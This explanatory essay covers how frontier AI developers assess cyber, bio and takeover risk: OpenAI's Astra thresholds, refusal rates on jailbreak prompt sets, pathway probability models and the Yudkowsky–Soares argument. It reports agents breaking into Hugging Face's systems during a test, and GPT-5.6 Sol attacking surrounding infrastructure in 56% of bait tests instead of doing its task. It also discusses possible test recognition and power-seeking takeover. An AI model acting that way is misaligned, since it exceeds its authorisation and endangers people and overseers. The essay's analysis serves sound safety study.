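These results can be consistent, because OpenAI and Irregular may mean different things by "hardened". They also show that the threshold is less precise than it looks, since one browser and one operating system are hardly "many" systems, although both are very widely used. A tester who read the definition strictly could have decided that Astra did not meet it. OpenAI made the more cautious choice, which is sensible when failing to recognise a Critical model would do far more harm than protecting a weaker one too heavily.

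When OpenAI chose safeguards, it considered two harm pathways, one in which a malicious person uses Astra to attack critical systems and one in which Astra takes harmful actions that nobody has authorised. For the first, it described three disasters, including an attack on industrial control systems and an intrusion into international finance with multibillion-dollar consequences. For each, it asked whether Astra reduced the expertise, time, cost or effort that attackers would need. These questions are about the difference Astra makes to single steps, and OpenAI can answer them without estimating how likely the disaster is.

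OpenAI also tested barriers along both pathways. On a set of prompts designed to get around its refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of harmful cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That leaves the first barrier fairly weak against a persistent attacker. Someone who tried ten prompts drawn at random from that set would get past the refusals at least once with probability

1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 0.59

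though OpenAI's filters and account monitoring might still stop them.

OpenAI based its tests for the second pathway on a July incident in which its agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. It set up similar tasks with bait to see whether a model would attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of doing its assigned work. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 56% of tests and Astra in none. Unless Astra behaved better because it recognised the test, this is good evidence about a route that a model has already taken. It is weaker evidence about routes nobody has seen yet.

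### Below the Critical threshold

For biology, OpenAI had to judge whether Astra could help an expert create a dangerous new agent. Nobody can test this directly, so the company uses harmless prediction tasks that draw on some of the same skills. Astra fell short of the provisional threshold on all four:

| Task | Best Astra result | Provisional threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Whether altered viral shells assemble | 0.528 | 0.600 |
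| How mutations affect a human protein | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Which bat coronaviruses enter which cells | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| How a virus of bacteria evolves (lower is better) | 12.58 | 9.40 |

These scores describe a condition, but they matter only because of an assumed pathway in which designing a new agent is a bottleneck. OpenAI's advisers identified four other bottlenecks, including help with laboratory work and laboratory automation. A model that made these predictions poorly but excelled at practical work could do well on a part of the pathway that the four tasks do not measure. OpenAI plans to extend its tests to more pathways and describes its thresholds as preliminary.

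Anthropic gave a similarly split verdict on Claude Opus 5.5 in 2026, judging that it had reached CB-1, the first of the company's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, but not CB-2, the next. Like OpenAI's, this verdict is about the model's level of ability and does not establish how likely anyone is to use it for harm.

OpenAI also relies on a pathway to decide how much protection is enough. For known biological threats, it worries less about a single harmful answer getting through because it expects an attacker to need repeated, tailored help over many steps. If so, safeguards that stop most harmful answers can stop most attacks. Suppose an attacker needs eight separate answers, and each has a 20% chance of getting past the safeguards. With one try at each, the attacker has a 0.2⁸ chance of obtaining all eight, or about 1 in 390,000. But any attacker who needs only one answer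 would succeed 20% of the time, so an analyst who overlooked this shorter pathway would badly overrate the safeguards.

### Decisions since October 2026

On 5 November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to a small group of vetted customers and rated it Critical too. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI's researchers used the model to find 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser. It also helped develop working attacks on 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. These numbers make "many" easier to defend than two targets did. But people were working with the model, so the results alone don't show that it can do this "without human intervention". They illustrate the concern raised in the commentary that the danger could grow a great deal while a human attacker is still needed.

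OpenAI has also been moving towards arguments about the whole system. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, but treats full safety cases as an aspiration for now. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published by OpenAI on 18 November, organises safeguards by stage, with sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse and misalignment after release.

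A safety case can include both kinds of specification. Lee and colleagues distinguish claims about capability, such as saying that a model cannot do a certain harmful thing, from causal arguments that explain why a hazard arises or how a measure removes it. Capability claims are enough while models are too weak to be dangerous. Once OpenAI accepted that Astra was capable enough to be dangerous in cybersecurity, it could no longer rely on such a claim there and had to argue that its barriers would work.

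### Multiplying probabilities along a pathway

Some analysts put numbers on a whole pathway. They divide it into steps, estimate the probability of each step given the earlier ones, and multiply:

P(harm by this pathway) = P(step 1) · P(step 2 | step 1) · P(step 3 | steps 1 and 2) · …

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith did this in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, first circulated in 2021. He considered AI systems that can plan, understand their situation and outperform people at tasks that bring power, and estimated what would happen by 2070:

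| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps |
|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones | 40% |
| Some systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion in damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% |
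| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

Such a table mainly helps people see where they disagree. Its numbers are judgements, not measured failure rates. It also covers only one pathway, so treating 5% as the total risk from AI would mean assuming that every other pathway has a probability of zero.

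Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, show where such an omission enters the calculation. Let E be an existential outcome, which for them means extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation or permanent loss of human influence. Let K be an AI-related catastrophe on the scale of civilisation, and Q the probability of avoiding E after such a catastrophe. Then

P(E) = P(K) · (1 − Q) + P(E and not K)

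The last term covers outcomes that occur without a catastrophe, for example if people gradually hand over decisions to AI systems until they cannot take them back. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that analysts may leave this term out only if they explicitly assume it is zero.

Suppose that P(K) is 10% and Q is 95%. The first term is then 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.5%. If gradual loss of influence has a probability of 1%, the total is 1.5%, and an analyst who considered only catastrophes would have underestimated it by a factor of three. Leaving out a term can only lower the estimate, because no probability is negative. The final estimate can still be too high if the analyst overestimated the probabilities of the listed steps.

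Splitting a forecast into many steps can also make an outcome look too unlikely. In August 2015, the forecaster Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's route to the Republican nomination into six stages, gave him a 50% chance at each, and arrived at about 2%. Trump won, and although one surprise does not prove a 2% forecast wrong, Yudkowsky has used this case to warn of what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. People tend to forget that a candidate who has survived four stages has probably shown strengths that make the fifth easier. At 80% per stage, the product would have been 26%. Likewise, in a model of AI risk, if a system has already caused a trillion dollars in damage despite everyone's safeguards, that damage is evidence about how well people can stop it.

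### Whether a forecast of catastrophe needs a pathway

Sienicki and Sienicki think each step from an initial failure to an existential outcome needs its own empirical or theoretical argument. They call their study of these pathways and the barriers along them a failure-mode analysis, and they do not estimate a probability of extinction.

Astra's attack on the operating system, for example, is evidence for an early step. It does not show that someone would use such an attack on essential services, that the damage would spread faster than people could contain it, or that they could not rebuild. A claim of extinction requires still more evidence, because people live far apart, depend on infrastructure to different degrees, and can adapt. Sienicki and Sienicki also want separate evidence of permanence, because a society that has not recovered after fifty years may still recover later.

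Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take the opposite view in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that some outcomes are easy to predict even when the route to them is not. A beginner who plays chess against the best computer program will lose, but nobody can say by which moves, because anyone who could predict them would be as good as the program. In their view, a conflict between humanity and a far more intelligent AI would be similar, so a demand for the exact pathway is one that no human could meet even if the danger were real.

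The chess forecast is a conditional specification, and an exceptionally well-tested one. Under the Elo system of chess ratings, a player rated d points below the opponent has an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. With a gap of 800 points, this is about 0.01. The formula does not mention a single move, and people trust it because players have tested it in a vast number of games. The forecast about AI has no such record behind it. It extends a pattern from chess and other contests to a case that has never occurred.

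The chess comparison also assumes that both sides start with equal resources and that each wants the other to lose, which are both true in chess. A grandmaster with only a king and two pawns will lose to a competent amateur with a full set, so superior skill is not enough against an opponent with far more resources. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly treat a system's access to tools and its permission to act separately from its intelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a sufficiently intelligent AI to acquire the resources it lacks. That is plausible for a system connected to the internet and to millions of users, but it is an additional claim about the world that the chess comparison does not support.

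The two sides disagree less about pathways than it first seems. Yudkowsky and Soares leave out how an AI would win, but they give a causal account of the earlier steps that lead to a conflict. They argue that developers train AI systems without being able to choose the aims those systems end up with, and that a powerful system whose aims differed from its developers' would have no reason to leave people in control.

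Carlsmith's table gives a rough idea of how much the chess argument can contribute by itself. The argument bears mainly on the fifth step, whether power-seeking AI would succeed in disempowering humanity. Raising only that step, from 40% to 100%, increases the product from about 5% to about 13%. To get near the confidence of Yudkowsky and Soares, a reader also has to believe that safe systems are much harder to build and that unsafe ones will cause disasters. These are the third and fourth steps, and raising both to 95% as well brings the product to about 45%. Most of the remaining gap comes from the first two steps, about whether and when people will build such systems.

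For Sienicki and Sienicki, useful evidence would concern particular steps in a pathway to harm. Tests could show whether a dangerous ability carries over to the tools and permissions a deployed model has, and exercises could show whether operators can interrupt a harmful process in time. Evidence that an essential step is blocked would lower the estimated risk from that pathway, although analysts would still have to check for ways around the block.

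Yudkowsky and Soares would give such results little weight, since a cleverer system could find a way around any given barrier. Their argument would be weaker if evidence showed that developers can reliably determine a model's goals, including in situations unlike its training, or that a large advantage in intelligence usually fails to win real-world conflicts. They would treat Astra's clean record in the bait tests as slight evidence at best, because they expect a system's behaviour to change once it is powerful enough to succeed.

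This disagreement affects where developers should set their thresholds. If danger comes through identifiable pathways, it makes sense to test for the abilities each pathway requires, but if it comes from general superiority, developers need a limit on general capability. OpenAI's framework is built on the first idea, but in late November 2026 the company proposed something closer to the second. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for shared, adjustable limits on how far AI should surpass human abilities. They suggested measuring capability partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Such a limit could protect people against pathways nobody has thought of, but a perplexity value doesn't show which harms have become possible, so developers would need other evidence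 to decide where to set the limit.
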